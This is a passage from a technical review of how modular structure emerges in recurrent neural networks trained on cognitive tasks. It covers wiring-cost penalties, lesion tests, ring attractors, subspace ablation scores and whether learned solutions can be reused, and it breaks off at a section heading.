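### Spatially embedded RNNs

Another group, Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues, produced similar networks at about the same time. Their work on spatially embedded RNNs appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 20 November 2023. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *AI system self organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023) describes the system as a very simplified model of the brain under physical constraints.

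These networks became modular and "small-world", meaning that they had dense local groups and enough other links to connect any two units in a few steps. Units with similar functions ended up near each other, even though the networks used a mixed code, in which single units respond to several task variables at once. Units can therefore be grouped by function without each having only one function, and a search for single-function units could miss modules of this kind.

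A follow-up, *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024), found that spatial constraints lead to modular networks with a less random configuration. This held for both spiking networks and the usual kind, so it doesn't seem to depend on the simple state update that most of these studies use.

### Fixed positions and lesions

Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, took their cost function from the spatially embedded RNNs:

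$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \eta \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\, d_{ij}\, |w_{ij}|$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is 1 if a connection exists and 0 if it doesn't, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the cost. Each network has 131 hidden units at fixed random points on a circle and fewer than 10% of the possible recurrent connections. The units can't swap positions, so training moves the connections instead. It repeatedly drops some connections and grows the same number of new ones, with short connections more likely than long ones.

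Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of recurrent network on recognising gestures, handwritten digits and human activities. Networks with the wiring cost were generally more accurate than those without it. They also varied $\eta$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$ in gated networks (GRUs) trained on the activity data. As $\eta$ increased, accuracy sometimes rose at first, then levelled off, and fell when the cost became too strong. $Q$ changed in a similar way and peaked near the range of $\eta$ that gave the best accuracy.

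A high $Q$ is hard to interpret here, because short connections on a circle can produce one before training, when no part of the network has a function. A circle of 131 evenly spaced units, each connected to its 11 nearest neighbours on either side, has 1,441 connections. If the circle is cut into four equal arcs, only 66 connections cross each cut, so about 82% lie within arcs, and $Q$ is about $0.82 - 0.25 = 0.57$.

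The lesion experiments by Zhang and colleagues are more useful. They searched for the division of the network with the highest $Q$, removed each resulting module in turn, and measured the change in accuracy on seven activities, such as walking, sitting and falling. They call these activities subtasks, but the activities are possible answers to one classification problem, not steps that several tasks share. Liu and colleagues worked in the opposite order, finding groups by function and then looking at where those groups were.

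In their example, the GRU with the wiring cost had four modules, and removing one could nearly abolish the recognition of some activities and leave others unharmed. To put a number on this, let $\Delta(i,m)$ be the relative change in accuracy on activity $i$ after the loss of module $m$. The selectivity of the module is the variance of these changes:

$$V_m = \Big\langle \big[\Delta(i,m) - \langle \Delta(i',m)\rangle_{i'}\big]^2 \Big\rangle_i$$

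A companion measure compares the effects of different modules on the same activity. Both measures were higher on average in GRUs trained with the wiring cost. The differences were significant at the 5% level with all three rewiring methods that Zhang and colleagues tried, over ten runs each.

The size of the modules could explain some of this. Without the wiring cost, the search returned more modules, and they were less distinct. Each had fewer units on average, so removing one should do less damage. If removing a module changes accuracy on two activities by −80% and 0%, $V_m$ is 0.16. If removing another module changes accuracy by −40% and 0%, $V_m$ is only 0.04, although that module is just as selective. Comparing each module with random sets of units of the same size, as Yang and colleagues did for the Anti units, would separate selectivity from the amount of damage.

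### Separating two halves by their activity

Modules can also come from a penalty that doesn't involve distances. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) penalised the mutual information between two fixed halves of a recurrent neural network (RNN), which is how much the activity of one half reveals about the activity of the other. A second network learns to estimate this quantity by detecting any dependence between the halves, while the RNN learns to remove that dependence and still do its task. The estimator takes 20 training steps for every step of the RNN.

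Besides the signal-separation task described earlier, Tomoda and colleagues used a simpler test of memory, in which an RNN has to remember two independent bits. Brief pulses on four input lines switch either bit on or off, and the network must hold both values until the next pulse. The obvious way to divide the task is for each half of the network to store one bit.

Over 20 runs, $Q$ was 0.299 ± 0.153 for the correlations between units' activity and 0.114 ± 0.049 for the sizes of the recurrent weights. If a network is divided into two halves with equal total connection weight, a $Q$ of 0.114 means that about 61% of the weight lies within the halves, compared with 50% by chance. About half the runs developed a clearly modular weight matrix, while the $Q$ for weights stayed below 0.1 in the other ten.

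In the failed run that Tomoda and colleagues show in detail, one half handled both bits, and the other had lost most of its connections and carried mainly noise. Noise shares no information with anything, so silencing a half satisfies the penalty just as well as dividing the task. Tomoda and colleagues describe the ten failed runs as functional specialisation without structural modules, but this run doesn't fit that description well, because the halves didn't divide the task. If the other failures are similar, they aren't examples of function without structure either.

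The penalty didn't improve performance. All 20 runs with it and all 20 without it succeeded, and the difference in error was not significant. Without the penalty, most units responded to both bits. The task therefore has at least two equally good solutions, and training produced the modular one only with the penalty. These modules have no location, so they can resemble anatomical modules only in how their units are coupled, not in how close together the units are.

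### Function first or structure first

Tomoda and colleagues report that functional modules developed before anatomical ones. In the memory task, $Q$ for activity rose steeply within the first 300 training steps, while $Q$ for the weights rose more slowly. These results cover only the ten runs that ended with clear structure. The order was the same in the signal-separation task, where they averaged all 20 runs. They suggest that functional specialisation probably drives the change in the weights.

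Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, report the opposite order. Each of the 100 units in their RNNs represents a different region in the left half of the human cortex. The training penalty includes the term $1 - r$, where $r$ is the correlation between the recurrent weights and the closeness of the corresponding regions in real brains. The networks learn to recognise which of three successive stimuli matches an earlier one.

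Early in training, while accuracy was still 0%, the weights quickly came to resemble the brain's geometry. The network's activity then became better at predicting brain scans of people doing a different memory task. Accuracy improved last, and as it improved, the weights moved partly away from that geometry.

The two results don't really conflict, because the papers use "function" to mean different things. Tomoda and colleagues measured whether two groups of units behave differently. Beyh and colleagues measured how well a whole network's activity matches brain activity, and did not lesion modules to see what each one does.

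The order in which functional and anatomical modules appear in each study also follows closely from what the training rewards. The mutual-information penalty acts on activity and doesn't directly reward separate weights. The signal-separation networks showed that separating the weights depends largely on an additional penalty on large weights. Beyh and colleagues directly reward a pattern in the weights, measured by a correlation. Because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights, small adjustments to tiny starting weights can raise it long before the network can do anything. Neither study can show which kind of module comes first in a network trained without such penalties.

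Liu and colleagues write that functional and anatomical clustering "emerge together" under BIMT, but they examined the networks only after training, when both were present, so either could have come first.

Beyh and colleagues also found that their constraints lowered accuracy and slowed training. Unconstrained networks reached 92% accuracy and needed about 4,000 rounds of training to level off. Networks with the geometric penalty reached 76% and needed about 11,700. These networks also had restricted inputs and outputs, with stimuli entering only through visual regions and answers read only from a separate set of regions. This second restriction probably caused most of the accuracy loss, since networks with it alone reached 74%. They took about 21,200 rounds, so adding the geometric penalty nearly halved the training time. Beyh and colleagues did not train networks with the geometric penalty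 and unrestricted inputs and outputs, which would be the closest match to the networks of Liu and colleagues.

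## Modules as dynamics and as directions in activity space

Functional and anatomical modules are both groups of units, but a trained network can also hold a reusable solution that can't be described by listing units. The solution may be a pattern in how activity changes over time, which Driscoll and colleagues call a dynamical motif, or it may be a subspace of the population activity. Motifs matter for Liu and colleagues' argument because a motif can depend on the input and still be stored in the weights.

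### Fixed points

A network without noise follows the single rule $\mathbf{h}_{t+1} = F(\mathbf{h}_t, \mathbf{u})$ while its inputs are constant. A fixed point is a state that this rule leaves unchanged, so $F(\mathbf{h}^*, \mathbf{u}) = \mathbf{h}^*$.

One tanh unit with an autapse of weight 2 is enough to show how fixed points work:

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t + b)$$

With an input of $b = 0$, the unit has fixed points at 0, 0.957 and −0.957. Near a fixed point, each step multiplies a small deviation by the slope $2(1 - h^{*2})$. The slope at 0 is 2, so small deviations double. At the outer points it is 0.17, so they quickly disappear. A unit that starts slightly above 0 ends at 0.957 and one that starts slightly below ends at −0.957, so the unit can store one bit.

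If $b$ rises to 0.3, the two stable points move to 0.978 and −0.908, and the unit still stores its bit. When $b$ reaches 0.533, the lower stable point meets the unstable one and both vanish. Such a qualitative change is called a bifurcation. The weight stays at 2 throughout, and if $b$ returns to 0, both memory states come back.

In a network with many units, the eigenvalues of a matrix take the place of the slope. Deviations shrink in directions with eigenvalues below 1, grow in directions with eigenvalues above 1, and persist in directions with eigenvalues of about 1. A ring attractor is a closed loop of fixed points with an eigenvalue of about 1 along the loop and smaller ones in every other direction. If something pushes the state off the ring, the state returns to the same position along it, so that position can store an angle, such as a stimulus direction of 90°.

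Trained networks have only approximate rings. Driscoll and colleagues searched numerically for states where

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - F(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{u}) \rVert^2$$

is small. They accepted values from $10^{-15}$ up to $10^{-3}$, depending on the case. At the upper end the state still moves by about 0.045 per step, so some of their "fixed points" are places where activity is slow but not at rest.

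### One ring for remembering and responding

Driscoll and colleagues first trained a network of 256 softplus units on Delayed Go alone. Before the stimulus, this network has a ring of fixed points and another fixed point at the ring's centre, where the state settles. The stimulus then moves the state outward in a direction that depends on the angle shown. When the stimulus ends, the inputs return to what they were before it, so the fixed points must do the same. But the state no longer starts at the centre, and it settles on the ring.

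When the fixation input drops, the fixed points move, and a ring appears in directions that the output weights can read. To find out whether this is a second ring or the first one in a new position, Driscoll and colleagues used input interpolation. They gave the network a series of blended inputs,

$$\mathbf{u}(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{u}_{\text{memory}} + \alpha\,\mathbf{u}_{\text{response}},$$

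and located the fixed points as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The network never receives the intermediate inputs in training. If the relevant fixed points move smoothly all the way, the two periods share a motif. In the one-unit example, interpolating between $b = 0$ and $b = 0.3$ gives a smooth path, while interpolating between $b = 0$ and $b = 1$ runs into the bifurcation.

The ring was present at every step, so the network uses the same ring attractor for memory and response. The change of input rotates the ring so that it affects the output.

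Something similar may happen in animals. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (Osako, Buschman and Sur, 2025) reports that mice reuse subspaces of neural activity within a single matching task. One subspace represents incoming stimuli, and another holds different types of memory. Reuse within a task is a weaker finding than reuse across tasks, because the mice learned all the parts of the task together.

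### Which tasks share a motif

Interpolating between rule inputs also showed that, in networks trained on both Delayed Go and Delayed Anti, the two tasks shared a single ring for memory. During the stimulus, each task had its own stable fixed point, with an unstable one between them.

Driscoll and colleagues tested whether small networks share a ring between tasks only because they lack the capacity for two. Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared motifs, so they conclude that sharing doesn't result from limited resources. However, if the large networks kept the usual penalties on weights and activity, a second ring would still have been penalised. The result is compatible with Béna and Goodman's finding that limited resources make modules specialise, because they asked whether two modules divide the work, not whether two tasks use the same solution.

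Driscoll and colleagues trained their main networks on 15 of the original 20 tasks. They dropped the other five because they had replaced each ring of stimulus inputs with two numbers, $A\sin\theta$ and $A\cos\theta$, which can't represent two simultaneous stimuli. They trained three networks for each of 48 combinations of settings and found shared motifs in every network design they explored.

The type of motif depends on what a task has to remember:

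- **A direction:** several tasks share a ring attractor.
- **A category:** DMC and DNMC, the two category-matching tasks, share a pair of point attractors, one for each category.
- **A direction and a strength:** the two context-dependent decision tasks share a plane of fixed points, because in this version they compare two successive stimuli.

It is puzzling that Driscoll and colleagues demonstrate the shared ring with two other decision tasks that also compare the strengths of successive stimuli. A ring doesn't store strength, so it can't hold everything these tasks need during the first delay. It would be enough after the second stimulus, when only the response direction matters.

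Some pairs of tasks share no motif, even in the same network. Driscoll and colleagues compared Anti with a reaction-time version of Go, in which the network responds as soon as the stimulus appears. Before the stimulus, the state settled in a different place for each task, and the stimulus then moved it through mostly separate subspaces. During interpolation, the relevant fixed point jumped to a new location and its stability changed.

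Interpolation can wrongly suggest that two tasks have separate motifs or that they share one. A bifurcation on the straight line between two inputs doesn't prove that the motifs are separate because, as Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge, another path might avoid it. A smooth path is weaker evidence of a shared motif when the two inputs are nearly the same, because a fixed point normally moves smoothly under a small enough change. The test is most convincing for tasks with very different rule vectors.

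Driscoll and colleagues plotted how close the starting states of each pair of tasks were against how similarly the states then moved, and found a continuum rather than two clear classes. The dynamics they found included fixed points but not limit cycles, closed loops that the state keeps travelling around. Limit cycles can help a network time its responses, so the interval and sequence tasks of Mod-Cog may need motifs that this work doesn't cover.

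### Lesions that damage one motif

Driscoll and colleagues also tested how lesioning clusters, as Yang and colleagues did, affects the fixed points. In one network of 128 softplus units, they silenced a cluster active during delayed responses. The fixed points in the stimulus period of Delayed Go hardly changed, but in the response period the ring of fixed points no longer rotated into the directions that drive the output, and performance fell in tasks with a delayed response. Silencing a cluster active for Anti stimuli impaired performance on the Anti tasks but left the fixed points of Delayed Go almost unchanged.

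These lesions causally link unit clusters to motifs, at least in the example network. But a motif need not correspond to exactly one cluster. The cut-off that divides units into clusters is arbitrary, and in two of the six lesions Driscoll and colleagues had to silence two neighbouring clusters together.

### What depends on the input and what the weights store

Rule and fixation inputs determine which fixed points exist and where they are, so a motif depends on the input as much as a functional cluster does. But the recurrent weights, which stay the same across tasks, determine how the fixed points respond to each input. In the one-unit example, a large $b$ removes a memory state but leaves the recurrent weight unchanged, so the state can return when $b$ is reduced.

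A network can keep a motif's dynamics even when a change of input makes the units that support them inactive. Motifs are therefore a counterexample to the inference by Liu and colleagues that functional modules may not last, since they depend on inputs. Further training, however, can change the recurrent weights and destroy the motif.

Storage doesn't require coupling between units either, since the memory units in the autapse pool store information without it. Driscoll and colleagues then taught trained networks new tasks by changing only the rule vector. This is a more direct test of reuse, which the next section discusses.

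### Why some motifs line up with units

Task periods were related in similar ways in softplus and tanh networks, so Driscoll and colleagues conclude that tanh networks also have clusters, but in directions that don't line up with single units. Their interference argument, described earlier, explains why non-negative networks use separate units instead.

A penalty on high activity gives a second reason. Let two signals $m$ and $r$ each range from −1 to 1 with a mean of 0, and suppose that two units have to carry both. If activity can't be negative, each unit needs an offset to keep it at or above zero:

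$$\text{separate:}\quad z_1 = m + 1, \qquad z_2 = r + 1$$

$$\text{mixed:}\quad z_1 = \frac{m+r}{\sqrt{2}} + \sqrt{2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{m-r}{\sqrt{2}} + \sqrt{2}$$

The mixed code needs larger offsets because $m + r$ can be as low as −2. In both codes, the average squared activity is the variance of $m$ plus the variance of $r$ plus the squared offsets. The squared offsets add up to 2 in the separate code and 4 in the mixed one, so the penalty is lower for separate units. If activity can be negative, neither code needs an offset, and the penalty is the same for both.

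This result depends on which combinations of the signals occur. If $m$ and $r$ are never extreme at the same time, so that $|m| + |r|$ never exceeds 1, the mixed code needs offsets of only $1/\sqrt{2}$. Their squares add up to 1, which favors mixing. The offsets depend on the most extreme combinations, not on how often each combination occurs. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) develops a general theory in which the separation of activities depends on the range of combinations that the signals take, not on whether the signals are statistically independent, and confirms its predictions in both feedforward and recurrent networks.

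The calculation works less well for signals that belong to different tasks. While a network performs a task that uses only $m$, the rule input can switch off the unit for $r$, which leaves a single squared offset of 1. The mixed code then needs offsets of only $1/\sqrt{2}$, so both codes incur the same penalty. The activity penalty therefore explains separation within a task better than separation between tasks, which still seems to require the argument about interference.

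### When the input makes separation necessary

The dimensionality of the input also matters. Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, studied networks that have to treat the same stimulus differently in different contexts. They distinguish explicit modules, in which single units specialise, from implicit ones, in which specialisation appears only across the population. In a newer version, *When and why modular representations emerge* (2026), they report that explicit modules emerge to support complex behaviour only when the input is low-dimensional. These modules emerged without anatomical constraints.

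A small example suggests why. Let $m$, $r$ and the context $c$ each be −1 or +1. The correct answer is $m$ when $c = 1$ and $r$ when $c = -1$. If the input consists of just these three numbers, no weighted sum of them is always right. Suppose the sum is $am + br + dc + e$, and its sign gives the answer. Consider the four cases in which $m$ and $r$ differ:

| $m$, $r$, $c$ | Correct answer | Requirement |
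|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1 | +1 | $a - b + d + e > 0$ |
| −1, +1, −1 | +1 | $-a + b - d + e > 0$ |
| +1, −1, −1 | −1 | $a - b - d + e < 0$ |
| −1, +1, +1 | −1 | $-a + b + d + e < 0$ |

Adding the first two requirements gives $e > 0$, but adding the last two gives $e < 0$. The network therefore has to combine the context with the signals before the readout, for example by having separate units for each context. A network that ignores the context and uses $m + r$ is right when the signals agree and at chance when they don't, so it is correct 75% of the time. Networks tended to learn this shortcut on the context-dependent tasks of Yang and colleagues.

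If each of the eight combinations activates its own input unit, the input has more dimensions, and a readout can give each combination the right answer. Hidden units no longer have to separate the contexts. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) adds, in its summary of Johnston and Fusi's work, that high-dimensional, unstructured inputs lead to either no modules or only implicit ones, depending on the structure of the outputs.

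Low-dimensional inputs can't be enough on their own to produce clear clusters of units in networks trained on cognitive tasks. Driscoll and colleagues used stimulus inputs of just four numbers, but their tanh networks still had no clear clusters.

Implicit modules can be as useful as explicit ones. Johnston and Fusi found that both kinds let a network learn and generalise quickly on new tasks. Modular representations helped with new contexts related to old ones, while less structured representations helped with unrelated ones. If this extends to recurrent networks trained on many tasks, a search for unit clusters would miss some networks well suited to reuse.

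Modular structure can also lie in the relation between different sets of weights. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) describes feedforward networks trained in one of two regimes to make context-dependent decisions. In the first, the input weights stay at their random starting values. The correlations between each unit's input and output weights show modular structure, but the units' responses to stimuli do not, so measuring activity alone would miss the modules. In the second regime, training also changes the input weights, and the units' responses become modular too.

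### Three levels of modularity

In October 2026, Saha and colleagues turned the idea of hidden modules into a causal test. They transform a network's activity with a matrix $\mathbf{Q}$ and divide the result into three parts:

$$\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{h} = [\,\mathbf{z}_A,\ \mathbf{z}_B,\ \mathbf{z}_{\text{res}}\,]$$

The first part is for task A, the second for task B, and the residual for everything else. What $\mathbf{Q}$ may do defines the level of modularity:

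- **Unit-level:** $\mathbf{Q}$ only reorders the units, so each part is a set of units.
- **Orthogonal:** $\mathbf{Q}$ can rotate the activity, so each part is a subspace at right angles to the others.
- **Linear:** $\mathbf{Q}$ can be any invertible matrix that doesn't stretch some directions too much more than others, so the subspaces no longer have to be at right angles.

Each level includes the one before it. Saha and colleagues train $\mathbf{Q}$ so that a linear readout can produce task A's correct outputs from $\mathbf{z}_A$ alone and task B's from $\mathbf{z}_B$ alone. This shows only that $\mathbf{z}_A$ and $\mathbf{z}_B$ contain the information needed for their tasks. For the ablation test, they run the network on new trials. At every time step, they transform the activity, set one part to zero and transform it back. They then measure accuracy on both tasks, with 500 trials each.

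The double-dissociation index (DDI) summarises the result:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\Big(\min(\Delta_A^{\text{sel}}, \Delta_B^{\text{sel}}) - \max(\Delta_A^{\text{col}}, \Delta_B^{\text{col}}),\ 0\Big)$$

Here $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ is the drop in accuracy on the task that an ablation targets, and $\Delta^{\text{col}}$ is the collateral drop on the other task. The index is the smaller of the two targeted drops minus the larger of the two collateral drops.

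Saha and colleagues also trained ten tanh networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a context signal. These networks were 87.2% accurate in both contexts. Removing the motion subspace reduced accuracy to 50.8% for motion and 83.6% for colour. Removing the colour subspace reduced it to 55.8% for colour and 84.6% for motion. The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the side effects are 0.036 and 0.026, so the averages give a DDI of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Only linear maps achieved this, while the unit-level and orthogonal scores were close to zero.

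The score can't go much above 0.37 unless an ablation makes the network worse than guessing, because a network that guesses between two answers is right half the time. A score of 0.28 is therefore fairly close to that limit.

With the linear level added, the scores for Anti and DM 1 in the networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks are:

| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-level | 0.59 | 0.00 |
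| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

With a tolerance of 36° on either side of the target, a random direction is right 20% of the time, so the practical ceiling on the score is about 0.8. The softplus networks come close to this ceiling, while the best tanh score is about 60% of it. Relative to their ceiling, the motion and colour computations, at about 75%, separated better than Anti and DM 1 did in tanh networks.

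The linear score for softplus is slightly lower than the orthogonal one, even though every rotation is also an allowed linear map, so the search doesn't always find the best map. But the linear scores match the highest values that Saha and colleagues found across all the subspace sizes and stretching limits they tried, so they are higher than typical scores.

### Could the separation come from the rule inputs?

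A flexible enough map might separate any two tasks. Saha and colleagues tested for this with two null controls, but only on the motion and colour networks. For each learned map, they tested 100 random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts in different directions. They also trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers. The average DDI in this comparison was 0.261 for the learned maps, 0.0009 for the random maps and 0.010 for the maps trained on shuffled answers. Flexibility alone therefore doesn't produce the result in those networks.

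For the networks with 11 tasks, the evidence comes from pairs of tasks that share a computation. The highest linear score for the pair DM 1 and Delayed DM 1 was 0.052 with softplus and 0.000 with tanh. For DM 1 and Context DM 1, it was 0.048 with softplus and 0.002 with tanh.

DM 1 and Delayed DM 1 have different rule inputs but didn't separate, so a difference in rule inputs is not sufficient for a high score. This matters because each task's rule input shifts the network's activity in its own pattern throughout the trial, and a subspace for Anti could include the direction of that shift. Setting the subspace to zero might then remove the signal that the task is Anti, even if the mechanism for performing the task were intact.

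The rule signals could still contribute to the score for Anti and DM 1. When two tasks share a computation, removing it impairs both, and this large side effect reduces the DDI to zero however well the rule signals separate. Anti and DM 1 share no computation that could hide the rule signals' contribution. Training $\mathbf{Q}$ reduces this concern, because the readouts have to produce responses that vary with the stimulus, and a constant rule signal contains no information about which direction to choose.

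A better control would set each subspace to its average over the task's trials at each time step, instead of to zero. That would keep the constant effect of the rule and remove only what varies with the stimulus. If the tanh score stayed near 0.47, the subspaces would have to contain the computations themselves.

### When stored computations interfere

Separate subspaces don't guarantee that computations leave each other alone. A network simple enough to solve mathematically shows why. Its recurrent matrix is a sum of parts, one for each of $P$ computations:

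$$\mathbf{W} = \sum_{\mu=1}^{P} D_\mu \sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbf{m}_{\mu r}\,\mathbf{n}_{\mu r}^\top$$

Computation $\mu$ has strength $D_\mu$ and uses $R$ dimensions of activity. Its vectors $\mathbf{m}$ and $\mathbf{n}$ have random Gaussian entries, so every computation involves all the units. In a large network with few computations, the subspaces of different computations are almost exactly orthogonal.

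They interfere anyway, because they share units that saturate. When one computation becomes strongly active, it drives many units toward the flat parts of their activation function. The average slope $g$ falls, which weakens recurrent signals in every subspace. Computation $\mu$ can sustain itself only if

$$g\, D_\mu S_\mu \geq 1,$$

where $S_\mu$ measures how strongly its own vectors feed activity back into its subspace. (It is the largest real part of the eigenvalues of their overlap matrix.)

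For example, two computations might both have $S = 0.8$ but strengths of 2.2 and 2. At low activity the slope $g$ is close to 1, so the products of strength, $S$ and $g$ are about 1.76 and 1.6, and both computations grow. The stronger one stops growing when $g$ has fallen to 1/1.76, or about 0.57. The weaker one's product is then only 0.91, so it dies out even though the strengths differ by only 10%.

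Adding more computations causes a second kind of interference. If their number grows in proportion to the number of units, the many small overlaps between subspaces add up to chaotic fluctuations. Past a critical ratio of computations to units, no computation dominates unless its strength increases.

A modest increase in $D_\mu$ is enough to select a computation in this network. A constant input along the computation's own directions does not select it, because the input changes the average slope equally for all computations. In the networks of Driscoll and colleagues, by contrast, a constant rule input switches between tasks without changing the weights.

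The random vectors probably explain the difference. They make all the units statistically alike, so the whole network has one average slope. If units fall into groups with different patterns of connections, each group can have its own slope, and an input can lower the slope in one group while another stays responsive. The rule inputs for Context DM 1 and Context DM 2 do this when they inhibit groups 2 and 1, respectively. Groups of units may therefore help a network select its motifs as well as carry them out. These groups don't have to be detectable from task variance, since tanh networks also switch tasks by rule input.

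## Can functional modules be reused? The argument and the evidence

Liu and colleagues make their case for anatomical modules in a few sentences, and they hedge it. Functional clustering "can be ephemeral", they write, and functional modules "could disappear" when the correlations among the inputs change. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. New tasks recombine subtasks that the network has already learned.
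2. Clusters of units with similar activity may reflect correlations among the inputs.
3. When those correlations change, such clusters dissolve.
4. A dissolved cluster leaves no solution for a new task to reuse.
5. Strong recurrent coupling keeps a solution in place.

Premise 1 is true by design for much of the 20-task battery. Premise 2 holds as a claim about what can happen, because the pool of autapses forms clusters from its input weights alone. The first problem is the inference that a solution is lost when its cluster vanishes, because a cluster is a pattern that a researcher finds in the activity, whereas the solution is stored in the weights.

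Liu and colleagues accept that functional clusters can serve several tasks at once, and even describe specialised clusters shared across tasks as an optimal solution to the 20-task battery. They doubt whether these clusters can also serve tasks that come later.

### What a reusable solution needs

Liu and colleagues call anatomical modules a "robust" basis for future tasks. The word covers three separate requirements.

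| Requirement | Meaning | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The weights that solve the subtask survive new inputs and further training | Training on a new task overwrites them |
| Sufficiency | Those weights do everything that the new task needs from the subtask | A ring attractor stores a direction, but the new task also needs the stimulus strength |
| Access | Training on the new task can cheaply bring the old solution into use | The new stimuli arrive on input lines that don't lead to it |

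A network can meet one requirement and fail the others. For example, freezing every weight guarantees persistence, but the frozen weights may be useless for the new task or impossible to reach. Premise 5 is only about persistence. The claim that inputs are easy to route to a compact module is about access, not sufficiency, and is doubtful for the reason given earlier.

### What happens when the inputs change

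Suppose one unit responds to the stimulus on ring 1 and another to the stimulus on ring 2, and the two rings nearly always show the same direction. The two units' activities are strongly correlated, so an analysis based on correlations groups them together. If the rings then show independent directions, the correlation vanishes and the group disappears, as premise 3 predicts. But no weight has changed, and each unit still responds to its own ring as before. The group returns as soon as the old stimuli do. In this case premise 3 is true but premise 4 is false.

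Persistence is at risk only if training continues on the new inputs. Gradient descent then changes any weight that affects the new error, even if the weight belongs to a strongly coupled module. BIMT, the training method with the distance penalty, even shrinks modules that no current task uses, because their weights don't affect the error and the penalty pulls them toward zero. How quickly they shrink depends on the optimiser, but the penalty is only slightly higher for a connection between neighbours than for an autapse, so an unused anatomical module should fade about as fast as an unused pool of autapses.

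### Two memories and a new stimulus code

The stimulus code can also change, so that the same directions arrive as different input patterns. This tests coupling more fairly because it compares a memory without coupling between units with one that depends on it.

Take four input lines, for 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. In the old code, each stimulus turns on its own line. The first memory is a pool of four autapses with a weight of 1, one per line. The second is a ring attractor. Its state starts at the centre, and each active line pushes it toward that line's direction, so pushes from opposite lines cancel. Now let the code change as follows:

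| Stimulus | Active lines in the new code | Pattern held by the pool | Push on the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° and 180° | (1, 0, 1, 0) | none |
| 90° | 90° and 270° | (0, 1, 0, 1) | none |
| 180° | 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | toward 0° |
| 270° | 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | toward 90° |

Both networks respond wrongly at first. The pool still holds four different patterns, so new output weights are enough to repair it. They can't repair the ring, because stimuli at 0° and 90° both leave its state at the centre, and no readout can tell them apart.

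New stimulus weights do repair the ring. If the four lines push the state by (−1, 0), (0, −1), (2, 0) and (0, 2), the stimulus at 0° produces a total push of (1, 0), and the other three also come out right. The recurrent weights and the readout stay as they were. New stimulus weights can repair the pool in the same way. (In both networks, a repair spoils the responses to the old code, unless the old code has lines of its own.)

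Both memories persisted through the change, and in this example the uncoupled one was easier to rescue. The ring provides error correction, so the stored signal doesn't fade. An autapse with a weight of 0.99 keeps only 45% of its value over the longest delay in the original battery, so noise of a given size at the end of that delay shifts the remembered direction about 2.2 times as far as it would if the signal hadn't faded. This is a good reason for coupling, but it applies to old tasks as much as to new ones.

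### The cost of a new rule line

In the 20-task battery, the stimulus code stays the same across tasks, and each new task adds a line to the rule input. The network keeps its learned input weights, but the new line's weights are untrained. In Liu and colleagues' network, one more task adds 400 weights to the existing 188,000. For these tasks, the question of reuse is therefore whether any rule vector is enough to perform the new task and, if so, how much training the network needs to learn it.

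A rule vector acts like a set of biases that apply during one task only. If $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the total input to the units at time $t$, before the activation function, the gradient for the rule vector of task $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mathbf{r}_k} = \sum_t \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mathbf{a}_t}$$

where $\ell$ is the error on that task. For a unit with a ReLU, the terms on the right are zero whenever the unit is off. If it is off throughout every trial of the new task, its rule weight gets no gradient, and training can't switch it on directly. The old solution would then persist without being accessible. Softplus units are safer, since their slope is never zero. At a total input of −3 it is still about 0.05.

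### Adding and subtracting rules

In 2019, Yang and colleagues tried to avoid using a new rule vector by giving trained networks combinations of the rule inputs for other tasks. To request Delayed Anti, they set the Anti line to +1, the Delayed Go line to +1 and the Go line to −1. The networks performed Delayed Anti well but failed with several other combinations.

The subtraction makes sense if rule vectors are sums of parts. Suppose that they contain a part $\mathbf{c}$ common to all tasks, and parts $\mathbf{g}$ for responding toward the stimulus, $\mathbf{a}$ for responding away from it and $\mathbf{m}$ for memory. Then

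$$\underbrace{(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{a})}_{\text{Anti}} + \underbrace{(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{m})}_{\text{Delayed Go}} - \underbrace{(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{g})}_{\text{Go}} = \mathbf{c}+\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{m},$$

which is the vector for Delayed Anti. Without the subtraction, the network would receive the common part twice, along with contradictory instructions about where to respond. Yang and colleagues did find additive structure of this kind in the rule weights. The average activity at the end of the stimulus showed it too, with nearly the same step from Go to Delayed Go as from Anti to Delayed Anti.

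A similar combination worked for context-dependent decisions with a delay, but not for the matching tasks. DMS requires a response if two successive stimuli have the same direction, and DNMS if they don't. DMC and DNMC apply the same rules to the stimuli's categories. DMC + DNMS − DNMC didn't produce DMS, though it should have if the networks had one switch between "match" and "non-match". Driscoll and colleagues later found a plausible reason. In their networks, DMC and DNMC shared attractors, while DMS and DNMS each had a task period that didn't cluster with any other.

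These tests are weaker evidence of reuse than they look. Driscoll and colleagues describe them as generalisation to new tasks without training, but the networks had already trained on all 20 tasks, including Delayed Anti. The combined rule may have led the network to a solution it had already learned under another label. The tests show that rule inputs have a useful structure, but not that a network can solve a task it has never practised.

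### Transfer to tasks left out of training

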